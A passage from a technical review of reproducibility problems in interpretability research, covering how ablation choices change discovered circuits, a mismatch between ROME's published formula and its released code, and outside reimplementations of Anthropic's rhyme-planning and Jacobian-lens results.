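These choices also affect which circuit researchers find. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program, so they know what every part does. One edge carries only information about token positions, which the program needs. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling puts back the same information and the edge seems unnecessary. Setting the edge's value to zero removes the information, so the edge appears essential.

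Earlier researchers tested three circuit-finding algorithms on two such programs. The algorithms used resampling, but the researchers graded them against the edges needed under zero ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead graded them against the edges needed under resampling, and changed two of them to ablate edges rather than nodes. With both changes, all three algorithms scored perfectly.

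They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Researchers can use zero ablation if they want the GPT-2 circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, or replace activations with their average over sentences where a name also comes next if they want to take that prediction for granted.

Resampling can also push a model towards a particular wrong answer. Miller and colleagues ablated an entire Pythia model on a task with three possible answers (football, baseball or basketball). With average values, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With resampled values it was 0%, because the replacement always came from a sentence about an athlete in a different sport.

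### A preregistered grid of specifications

Miller and colleagues mostly changed one or two choices at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) combined seven choices and measured how often the conclusion changes. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how these systems work. A circuit would be weak evidence if a second competent analyst would have submitted a contradictory one.

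Every option in the grid comes from a published implementation, and Mahale committed to the analysis plan before the main run. The grid combines seven objectives for finding a circuit, seven ablations, four kinds of corrupted sentence, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds. Two of the ablations don't use corrupted sentences, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. The grid therefore requires 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 circuit searches. Each search produces twelve specifications, one for each combination of metric and threshold, for a total of 18,480.

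One objective crashed every time because of an error in AutoCircuit, the library Miller and colleagues had released with their paper. This left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279, no circuit passed the threshold, so only 7,561 led to a claim.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim with two parts: whether early, middle or late layers dominate, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. For example, a claim might be "mainly late layers, sparse". Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different claims:

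F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that give claim c. Suppose five analysts study a model, and three report "early, distributed" while two report "late, sparse". The sum is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 and N(N − 1) is 20, so F is 1 − 8/20 = 60%. This matches a direct count, in which 6 of the 10 pairs disagree. If only one of the five analysts had disagreed with the rest, F would still be 40%, so a high flip rate doesn't require an even split.

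F was 73.2% across the grid, out of a maximum of about 89% for nine different claims. The most common claim, "early, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the second most common, "late, sparse", from 28.5%. No claim came close to the 80% agreement that Mahale proposes as the minimum for accepting a claim as evidence. Stricter versions of the rule require up to 95%.

The flip rate falls if the analysts agree on some of the choices in advance:

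| Held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed (which sentences the sample contains) | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Kind of corrupted sentence | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Objective for finding the circuit | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Agreeing on the metric helps most among the seven choices, but more than half of all pairs still disagree. The table doesn't show the effect of fixing several choices together. Fixing both the ablation and the corrupted sentences could matter a great deal, because their combination accounts for 78.8% of the variance in log circuit size, and size has the largest effect in the table.

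*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) supports the general finding. It also varied several settings at once on the same task in GPT-2 small and got many different circuits.

### How much of the disagreement is about size

Circuit size results from the seven choices rather than being one of them, and across the 7,561 surviving specifications it ranges from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. This makes the headline results harder to interpret.

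The median pair of circuits shares 4% of its edges, where overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number that appear in at least one. Overlap is necessarily low when circuits differ greatly in size. For example, a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit overlaps with it by only 0.1%. Given the published counts for each size, the median overlap would be only 5% even if every smaller circuit lay entirely inside every larger one. We can therefore infer very little from the median about whether the specifications produce circuits with the same edges. The mean overlap is more informative. It was 14%, compared with 29% for perfectly nested circuits, so the specifications do produce circuits with different edges, but the disagreement is smaller than the median suggests.

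Circuit size also explains much of the conflict between the two most common claims. Mahale writes that they contradict each other, since one places the behaviour in early layers and the other in late ones. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges led to the same claim. It must be "early, distributed", because the only other claim common enough to include them is about sparse circuits. These large circuits therefore make up two thirds of the circuits with the most common claim. Each contains almost a third of the model's edges, and a random selection of that many touches every attention head and MLP, so it is doubtful that "mainly early layers" means much for a circuit of that size. A sparse circuit in the late layers could also be the final part of a larger one, in which case both claims would describe the same computation.

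Even so, the disagreement remains when size is held constant. The 27.5% in the table combines flip rates of zero at the two largest sizes with rates between 34% and 58% at every other size. If the claim is only about layers, the rate at constant size is 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale set in advance.

The discovered circuits do contain real information about the model. Mahale compared them with random sets of edges of the same sizes. With size held constant, the discovered circuits flip in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. This advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 edges. Over all sizes together, the random circuits had the lower flip rate (67.7%), because large random circuits touch every component and so always give the same claim.

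The discarded specifications are a further weakness. The threshold rule removed 52.3% of them, and very unevenly:

| Metric | Specifications kept, out of 3,960 |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 |
| KL divergence | 1,467 |
| Logit difference | 1,270 |
| Sufficiency | 877 |

In work on explanations generally, comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when researchers remove the selected parts, and sufficiency measures how well those parts work alone. Because these metrics measure different things, some of the flips between metrics are not contradictions. Comprehensiveness also accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%, which gives its results extra weight in the 73.2%. Mahale reports both the discarded specifications and their imbalance.

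The grid covers only one model and one task, and the results come from a single-author preprint. Mahale preregistered a smaller version on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the preprint appeared. Mahale also calls the flip rate a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible ablations, but this doesn't follow, since adding specifications that mostly gave the most common claim would lower the rate.

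### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Two circuits with different edges might still carry out the same computation. If so, a high flip rate would show only that the search method picks arbitrarily among equivalent circuits.

Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Their models had to continue a repeated sequence, for instance by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits using words that ranged from rare to very common. Circuits for words of different frequencies shared between 37% and 76% of their edges on average, depending on the model. Circuits extracted repeatedly at the same frequency shared only slightly more.

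These differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. Makou and colleagues added the edges found only in the circuits for one frequency to a core shared by all. The extra edges improved accuracy on words of other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on words of their own frequency. Swapping internal activations between frequencies also gave no reliable sign of separate mechanisms. As a control, they trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms, and the same tests distinguished the two.

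Mahale tested the objection by checking whether pairs of circuits give correct answers on the same examples. They agreed on 60.3% of examples, but two circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − e)/(1 − e)

where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. If two unrelated circuits are each right 60% of the time, they'll both be right on 36% of examples and both be wrong on 16%, so e is 52%. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means perfect agreement. The result was 0.015, from which Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

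This test is weaker than it looks. Kappa compares which examples the circuits get wrong, and two circuits with the same basic mechanism could make different occasional mistakes. The smallest circuits were also right on only about 51% of examples. The paper doesn't specify how it scores answers, but if "right" means preferring Mary to John, this is no better than guessing, and disagreement between these circuits isn't evidence about circuits that can do the task.

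Kappa also stays below 0.05 at every size, even for circuits that are right about 95% of the time. This is surprising because some sentences should be harder than others for most circuits, which would raise kappa. The random seed may determine which sentences the sample contains. If so, and if the analysis matched sentences across seeds by their position in the sample, kappa would be close to zero whatever the circuits did. The paper doesn't specify whether every circuit was scored on the same sentences, but its code is public, so somebody could check.

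The two papers may both be right about their own circuits. Makou and colleagues changed the words but not the method, and nearly all their circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the method and included circuits that do much worse. Nobody has yet applied the activation-swapping test to only those circuits from Mahale's grid that perform the task well.

### Unrecorded choices and contestable choices

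Wang and colleagues did not record how many sentences they averaged over, so Miller and colleagues had to guess the number from a bug in related code. A stored record would have removed the need to guess. Most of the errors in the earlier sections, such as a duplicated start token or a layer number off by one, could also have been found from stored records.

Competent researchers can disagree about whether to use average or resampled values, even when they know exactly what each other did. A record lets a reader see why their scores differ, but doesn't make the scores agree. Every specification in Mahale's grid is fully recorded, down to the seed, and 73.2% of pairs still lead to different claims.

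Researchers can settle some contestable choices by saying precisely what they want to know. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit described as a set of edges should be tested on edges. A reader of the LessWrong post went further and suggested that any sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation, and the person who replied agreed. This seems right for the choice between zero ablation and averaging, because the two options reflect different ideas of what the circuit should explain. It is harder to see what question would decide among five random seeds or between two reasonable thresholds.

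Where no such question exists, researchers can run several options and report how the result varies. *The Parliament in the Model* describes a method that repeats the search for a circuit under many settings and keeps the edges that appear in more than half of the resulting circuits. This should remove edges that depend on one unusual setting, but it can also remove edges that matter. Suppose a model has two circuits that share no edges and can each do the task, and the search finds one under half of the settings and the other under the rest. The consensus circuit is then empty, because no edge appears in more than half of the results. The backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest that this kind of redundancy is a practical concern.

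The result also depends on who lists the settings. Under Mahale's rule, a company that wants 80% agreement could leave out the metrics that contradict its preferred claim. The rule requires a citation for each option the company includes, but doesn't require it to include options that others could defend.

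## ROME model editing: code that departed from the published equations

A record of how a measurement was made helps only if the code matches it. The paper on ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, gives a formula that uses one vector in four places, but the released code used a different vector in two of them. This barely affected the published scores, but some edits made with the code made the model unusable, and researchers at first blamed the method rather than the code.

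### How ROME rewrites a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a model stores a fact such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", and then restored one activation at a time to its original value. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. Further tests suggested that the MLPs in the middle layers store the facts.

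ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) tests this idea by rewriting one of those MLPs. Meng and colleagues treat the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a lookup table that maps a key representing the subject to a value representing the model's stored information about it. The key is the vector that enters W at the subject's last token. It depends on the words before the subject, so they average it over various random prefixes to get k̄. They use gradient descent to find a new value, v, that makes the model give the new answer. They also estimate the uncentred covariance C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of ordinary text, from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia.

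The new matrix Ŵ should return v for k̄ and otherwise disturb the stored associations as little as possible. The solution to this least-squares problem is

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk̄)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄)

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one. It moves the output for every input x in the same direction, v − Wk̄, and only the amount differs:

(Ŵ − W)x = (v − Wk̄) · (k̄ᵀC⁻¹x) / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄)

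When x = k̄, the fraction is 1, so the output becomes exactly v. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the total change small for the keys of ordinary text.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME one edit at a time on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. The score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, how often it does so for paraphrased prompts, and how often it still gives the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects. ROME scored 89.2 on GPT-2 XL, and the next best method scored 66.9.

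### Edits that broke the model

Two years later, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied up to 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. ROME inserted almost every fact until, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit broke the model. The model lost nearly all the earlier edits, could no longer be edited and failed at ordinary language tasks. Gupta and colleagues called such an edit a "disabling edit". On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as a normal edit did.

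They used the standard implementation and called the breaking point "a fundamental feature of ROME". A month later, *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reported that a single ROME edit, with no earlier edits, could collapse each of the three models tested.

### The wrong key in two places

Gupta continued the investigation with another team. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, first studied the derivation and found no reason for such large updates. Then they compared it with the code, which computes

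Ŵ = W + (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

Here k₀ is the key from the prompt with no prefix. The code uses it instead of k̄ in the correction and in one of the two places where k̄ appears in the denominator. According to the notes to the corrected version on Ecosyste.ms, the mismatch is easy to miss in the code because one script computes C⁻¹k̄ and another computes the rest.

In the published formula, the denominator k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄ is a kind of squared length, so it is positive for any nonzero key. The code's denominator combines two different vectors, so it can be close to zero or negative if they point in unrelated directions.

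In an invented example with two dimensions, let C be the identity matrix, k̄ = (2, 0) and k₀ = (0.02, 2). The table shows what fraction of the correction each version adds to the output:

| | Published formula | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 4 | 0.04 |
| Fraction added at k̄ | 1 | 100 |
| Fraction added at k₀ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Fraction added at an unrelated key, (1, 1) | 0.5 | 50 |

The code returns exactly v for the bare prompt, whatever k₀ and k̄ are, because its numerator and denominator cancel when x = k₀. The edit therefore looks successful on the prompt used to insert it, even if it has ruined the output for every other prompt. When k₀ and k̄ are similar, as they are for most facts, the code and the published equations give nearly the same result.

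### Why only some facts caused collapse

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, reached the same diagnosis and describe the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. Several of these researchers had also worked on the *Butterfly Effect* paper. In GPT-2 XL, they found the average size of the denominator was 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal edits, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

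They also explained which facts are affected. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the subjects that caused collapse were a single token at the very beginning of the prompt. The first token of a text has unusual activations in these models. Adding a prefix moves the subject away from that position, so its key with a prefix is very different from its key without one. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models survived the same edits because their tokenizers put a start token first. When Yang and colleagues removed it, these models collapsed too. (Llama 2 also collapsed on 21 other facts, whose subjects end in a full stop, and nobody has explained why.)

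The reported percentages imply 77 collapse cases for GPT-2 XL. If CounterFact contains no others, about one edit in 285 disables the model, which fits the earlier finding that sequential editing broke down after 100 to 1,000 edits.

### What the repair changed

Gupta and colleagues tested two consistent versions of the formula. One, r-ROME, follows the paper and uses k̄ everywhere. The other, p-ROME, uses k₀ everywhere. They applied 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first each to a fresh model and then all in sequence:

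| | Released code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, single edits | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |
| Score, edits in sequence | 57.53 | 80.20 | 75.64 |
| In sequence: prefers the new answer | 62.43% | 97.92% | 99.94% |
| In sequence: same, paraphrased prompts | 59.12% | 96.23% | 94.05% |
| In sequence: similar subjects unaffected | 52.05% | 59.52% | 52.57% |

The improvement on sequences is large. A model that chose between the old and new answers at random would score 50, so a score of 57.53 means very little of the editing had survived. The smaller gain on single edits is less certain. Meng and colleagues had reported 91.5 for GPT-J with their own code, using 2,000 facts, and Gupta and colleagues don't explain why they got only 89.32. On GPT-2 XL, the repair made almost no difference to single edits (89.35 before and 89.18 after).

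Yang and colleagues made the same repair as r-ROME. Among the GPT-2 XL edits that had caused collapse, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the unedited model's 68.8. But the edited model gave the new answer in only 5% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama 2, compared with over 90% for normal facts. Most of the edits failed because the test uses the bare prompt, whose key is k₀. In the invented example, the published formula gives the full correction at k̄ but only a hundredth of it at k₀.

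To fix this, they also put a random prefix in front of the test prompts, which raised success to between 91% and 100%. This changes only the test, so somebody who types the bare prompt will still usually get the old answer. In principle, p-ROME avoids the problem because it returns v for the bare prompt and its denominator is always positive, but Gupta and colleagues don't report its results on these facts separately.

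### What still degrades

The repair removed ROME's sudden collapses, but Gupta and colleagues say that performance on other tasks still declines gradually over many edits. Their table also shows damage to facts about similar subjects. After 5,000 edits with r-ROME, the model gave the true answer the higher probability in 59.5% of these cases, whereas Meng and colleagues measured 83.0% for unedited GPT-J.

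Other editing methods that don't have this bug also collapse. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on Llama 3 8B. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edits several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts updates to directions that should leave existing knowledge unchanged. Both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to how methods treat earlier edits. ROME's C contains the keys of ordinary text but not those of facts already inserted, so each edit can overwrite the previous ones. For such methods, they prove an upper bound on weight size that grows linearly with the number of edits. If a method adds earlier keys to C, the bound grows only logarithmically. Their own method gives the same weights as making all the edits at once, and its bound is constant. These bounds describe only the worst case, but the three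 kinds of method ranked in the same order in their experiments.

With the new method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of facts after 10,000 edits, but it succeeded on only 49.0% of paraphrased prompts. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. The equivalence is exact only if the keys and corrections stay fixed, and they don't when an edit to one layer changes the inputs to the next.

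Liu and colleagues also report that methods ignoring earlier edits usually degrade within a few hundred edits, which is hard to reconcile with r-ROME's score of 80.20 after 5,000 edits. The studies edited different layers, and Gupta and colleagues don't say clearly whether they tested each fact immediately after inserting it, which would miss any later forgetting, or only at the end.

Two other 2026 papers also report that repeated editing still damages models. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links this to damage along the dominant singular directions of the weight matrices, those in which a matrix amplifies its input most. It reports that protecting these directions helps over up to 20,000 edits. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead edits a sparse set of components, and reports that models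 kept their general abilities after 3,000 edits while models edited with existing methods deteriorated. These results support the early papers' finding that repeated editing damages models, though those papers wrongly treated ROME's sudden collapse as part of the method.

### Why a rerun could not find the fault

When Gupta and colleagues reran the released code on GPT-2 XL, they got a score of 89.35, against the published 89.2. By most standards that is a successful reproduction, but both runs used the wrong key in the same two places, so comparing their scores couldn't reveal that the code differed from the formula.

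The score of a reimplementation from the equations would not have revealed that the released code departed from them. r-ROME, which follows the equations, scored 89.18 on GPT-2 XL, matching the published figure. The 77 collapse cases are only 0.35% of CounterFact, so failing all of them would barely change an average. The released code also passed the main test on these cases, since it returns v for the bare prompt.

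The published formula and the released code differ clearly in their updates for individual facts. A team with its own implementation of the formula could edit the same single-token subject with both and find that one changed the weights hundreds of times as much. It could also check whether Ŵk̄ = v, as the derivation requires. The formula always meets this requirement, while the released code generally doesn't, though the error is small for most facts. Rerunning the code gave a clue, because it prints the denominator (divided by the length of C⁻¹k̄) for every edit, but a user who didn't know what value to expect had no reason to worry about a small one.

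Gupta and colleagues found the fault by comparing the code with the equations, after the equations failed to explain the large updates. Somebody who reimplemented ROME without looking at the code would have faced other discrepancies in the published descriptions. Meng and colleagues' main text describes 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but their appendix describes 20 prefixes, ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens. Meng and colleagues report editing layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, while Yang and colleagues give the edited layer as 17, which may be the same layer numbered differently. These discrepancies would prevent an exact match but would be unlikely to explain a difference of two orders of magnitude on a few facts.

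Meng and colleagues had tried a version without prefixes. In that version k̄ and k₀ are the same vector, so it should have avoided the mismatch. It scored 86.1, lower than the version with prefixes, so they had no reason to prefer it.

When a paper and its code disagree, it can also be unclear what the method's name refers to. ROME's published scores came from the code, but the derivation justifies a different update. In a request titled *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Gupta asked the maintainers of EasyEdit, a library of editing methods, to include the correction. They agreed to add it as r-ROME alongside the existing ROME, so a paper that reports using EasyEdit's "ROME" may well have used the uncorrected code. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses EasyEdit's ROME to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 XL. It also drops another method, MEND, whose poor results it attributes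 to a likely implementation error in the library.

The mismatch may also affect what ROME shows about where models store facts. Correcting the code hardly changes the single-edit score on GPT-2 XL, so the finding that edits to a middle layer work well seems to hold. But Meng and colleagues also found that edits at earlier tokens worked worse than edits at the subject's last token, and they took this as support for their account of where facts are stored. Some of those earlier tokens were probably the first in the prompt, where the released code makes its most destructive updates, so the bug could explain part of the difference. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the corrected formula.

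## Reimplementing results first obtained on closed models

Gupta and colleagues could trace ROME's collapses to a wrong vector because the code, the equations and the models were all public. When a company reports a result on a closed model, outsiders often have only a written description and must use a different model, so their work is both a reimplementation and a replication. Outsiders have recently tried this with three results that Anthropic first reported on its Claude models.

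### Planning a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model writing a rhyming line could choose the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. In 2025, Anthropic reported evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyme first. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

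Anthropic's researchers studied this with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of 30 million features. A CLT is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates the outputs of the model's MLPs with a sum of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. The researchers traced backwards from "rabbit" and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.

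They then intervened at one token at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features, adding a "green" feature found in another poem, and measuring the probability of a different final word. That probability is flat across positions except for a spike when the intervention is at the newline, several tokens before the final word. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. It isn't entirely clear what counted as a success, since one published example ends in "timid hare" after an injection of "rabbit".

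### The same shape at a different token

In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Jacopin tried the experiment on four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, combined with public CLTs to give seven test cases. Lacking tools to trace features backwards from an output in these CLTs, Jacopin compared the direction each feature writes with the model's token vectors and kept the features that write a rhyming word. This method finds features that make a model output a word, but it could miss features that represent the word as a plan.

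Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. In the poem given to Gemma, for example, the third line ends in "about", and Jacopin injected a feature for "around". The intervention held the features of the natural rhyme at −s and added the new feature at +s, where s is the steering strength.

All seven cases again gave a flat line with one spike, but the spike was at the last token of the prompt (in one case the token before it), right next to the missing word. The intervention had no effect at any newline. Jacopin had reproduced the shape of Anthropic's figure but not the mechanism, because a change made immediately before the rhyme is compatible with improvisation.

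The position of the spike is weak evidence by itself. Random features also had their largest effect at the last token, in 10 of 10 draws on Gemma, 9 of 10 on Llama and 6 of 10 on a Qwen model. A change at that token directly affects the next-word prediction, whereas a change at an earlier token affects it only through attention. The size of the spike is more informative. No random feature raised the probability of the word it promoted most above 0.003, while the rhyme features reached 0.48 on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama. An earlier paper by Jacopin described similar plots as a replication of Anthropic's figure, although the spike was at the last token there too.

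### Unpublished strengths and baselines

Anthropic published neither a numerical steering strength nor a baseline probability for this experiment, and its plots are interactive graphics without a table of values. Jacopin therefore tried eight strengths, from 0.5 to 100, at every token. The table gives the best result for five of the seven cases. In the other two, both on Qwen3 models, the probability rose by at most a factor of 5.4.

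| Model | Probability of the injected word before | After | Best strength | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.482 | 25 | 10 million times |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.853 | 25 | 806,000 times |
| Qwen3-0.6B, older CLT | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 25 | 33,860 times |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer CLT | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 157 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 16 times |

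The best strength varies by a factor of 25. In the fourth row, the effect weakens steadily as the strength rises, so a researcher who carried over Gemma's setting would have underestimated the effect. The choice of injected feature mattered even more. In the third row, Jacopin first used the feature that best matched the rhyme group and got only a 3.5-fold increase. The 33,860-fold increase came from a feature chosen to match the particular word. On another rhyme, the group feature did three times as well as the word feature.

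The third row also shows why a baseline matters. The word's probability increased by a factor of 33,860, but from a baseline so low that the word is still less than 1% likely and would almost never appear in the model's text.

Jacopin tried all eight strength values at the newline and nothing happened, so a wrong guess about strength can't explain the result there, though a wrong choice of features could.

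### When the injected word counts as a success

A model has nothing to plan if the prompt stops just before the rhyme, so Jacopin also ended the prompt at the newline before the last line, intervened there, and let the model write the whole line. Gemma began 703 of 720 lines with "around" when steered, and none when not steered. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which starts with the injected word and keeps the original rhyme.

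Jacopin had decided in advance to count the lines whose last word belongs to the injected word's rhyme group. That count rose from 21 to 38, which looks like a small success (p = 0.03). But a line that begins with "around" and also ends with it counts as a changed rhyme, even if the model is only repeating itself. Jacopin recounted under stricter rules, of which these are two:

| Lines that count, out of 720 | Without steering | With steering |
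|---|---|---|
| Last word in the "around" rhyme group | 21 | 38 |
| Same, but the last word isn't "around" | 17 | 23 |
| Same, but "around" appears nowhere in the line | 17 | 0 |

The last row doesn't support Jacopin's conclusion, based on the strictest rules, that steering removes the rhyme changes the model would have made by itself. Steering put "around" into 703 lines, so only 17 steered lines could count, compared with 715 unsteered ones. At the unsteered rate of 2.4%, we would expect 0.4 successes in 17 lines, so finding none is unremarkable. The middle row is the fairest comparison, and it shows no clear effect (p = 0.42). Even the most generous count gives 5% of lines, far below Anthropic's 70%.

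Anthropic's figure could have the same problem, since it counts lines that end in the injected word. But the few published examples contain the word only once, at the end of a sensible line, so repetition is unlikely to explain much of the 70%.

### A test without features

To avoid depending on the choice of features, Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which the fourth line should rhyme with. Jacopin then copied the newline's entire residual stream, at every layer, from one poem into the other. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying (p = 0.12). The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. Jacopin ran it only on Gemma, because Llama rarely rhymed on such poems.

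The model could still attend to the last word of the third line, which the copying left unchanged. So the activations at the newline don't determine the rhyme in Gemma, but they may still contain information about the rhyme. The copied activations differed between the two poems.

Jacopin also found errors in earlier code. The code took the CLT's input from after the MLP instead of before it, which made three rhyme features seem active at the last token (0.98, 0.25 and 0.36). At the correct hook point, all three were exactly zero. The steering experiments couldn't reveal this error because they use only the directions that features write. Jacopin found it by checking whether the CLT could reconstruct the MLP's output. With input from the correct hook point, the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the actual output was 0.945 at one layer. With input from the wrong one, the reconstruction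 was worse than predicting zero. A wrong assumption about the start token also made the code measure "self" instead of "myself" on Qwen3. A change in software versions moved one headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687 with identical weights.

Model size is the most obvious remaining explanation. Jacopin cites Hanna and Ameisen, who report that rhyme planning in Qwen3 models strengthens between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In a single-author preprint, Jacopin tested models only up to 2.6 billion parameters and describes planning at the newline as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

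### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The second result is a method for reading activations as words. Its predecessor, the logit lens, treats an activation from a middle layer as though it came from the last one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the activation at some layer, norm is the model's final normalisation, and W is the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token. The logit lens works only to the extent that the middle layers use the same directions as the last layer. If a model represents "Paris" along one direction in layer 10 and along another in the last layer, the lens will decode layer 10 incorrectly.

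In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed a correction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first multiply the activation by a matrix J, with one such matrix for each layer:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h)), where J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

The derivative, called a Jacobian, describes how a tiny change to the activation at token t changes the final activation at token t′, which is the same token or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. The top words from the lens are those the activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, on average over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues say these words neither repeat the input nor predict the next token, and warn that readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly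 noise.

Outsiders are better placed here than with the poems, because Anthropic released its code.

### A loss at every layer of GPT-2

A self-described beginner reimplemented the Jacobian lens for GPT-2 small and medium, using AI to write the code. The first check set J to the identity matrix, in which case the Jacobian lens must give the same result as the logit lens, and the results were identical. The second check compared the computed derivatives with finite differences, which are estimated by changing an activation slightly, rerunning the network and measuring how much the output changes. The largest relative error was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷.

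The test then measured how high each lens ranked the model's own most likely next token on 60 new prompts. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. In early layers its median rank was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens is counted as better at one of 23 layers, but its listed rank there is 221 and the logit lens's is 220, so that win may be a mistake.

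One setting had a large effect. The code can leave out the first few tokens of each sequence when it averages the derivatives:

| Initial tokens skipped | Mean of the early layers' median ranks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,320 |
| 16 | 1,937 |
| 32 | 408 |

Owen and colleagues found that the first tokens of a text have unusual activations in many models. These tokens can distort the average, but the Jacobian lens still did worse at every layer when the first 32 were skipped. The rank was still falling at 32, the largest value tried, so we don't know where it would have settled.

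Neither correctness check could have detected a bad value for this setting, because neither tests which derivatives go into the average. The identity check covers only what happens after the multiplication by J, and the finite-difference check covers only the individual derivatives. *JLence*, another reimplementation of the lens, includes a check of the average. At the last layer, the derivative is the identity matrix when t′ = t and zero when t′ is later. A sequence of S tokens has S(S + 1)/2 pairs with t′ ≥ t, and in S of them the two tokens are the same, so each diagonal entry of J must equal 2/(S + 1). For 128 tokens that is 2/129, or 2/113 if the code skips the first 16.

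### How much the GPT-2 result counts for

The beginner fitted the lens on 30 sequences and then on 150, whereas Anthropic used 1,000. The smaller samples probably aren't why the lens lost. Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked to review the work, points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that, in the original tests, fitting on 10 prompts worked almost as well as fitting on 1,000.

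The choice of test matters more. The logit lens is suited to ranking the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that their lens predicts that token. According to Nanda, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single token only slightly outperformed the logit lens even in Anthropic's own comparison, and the rest of the advantage came from including later tokens. Earlier researchers had also found that the logit lens works well on GPT-2.

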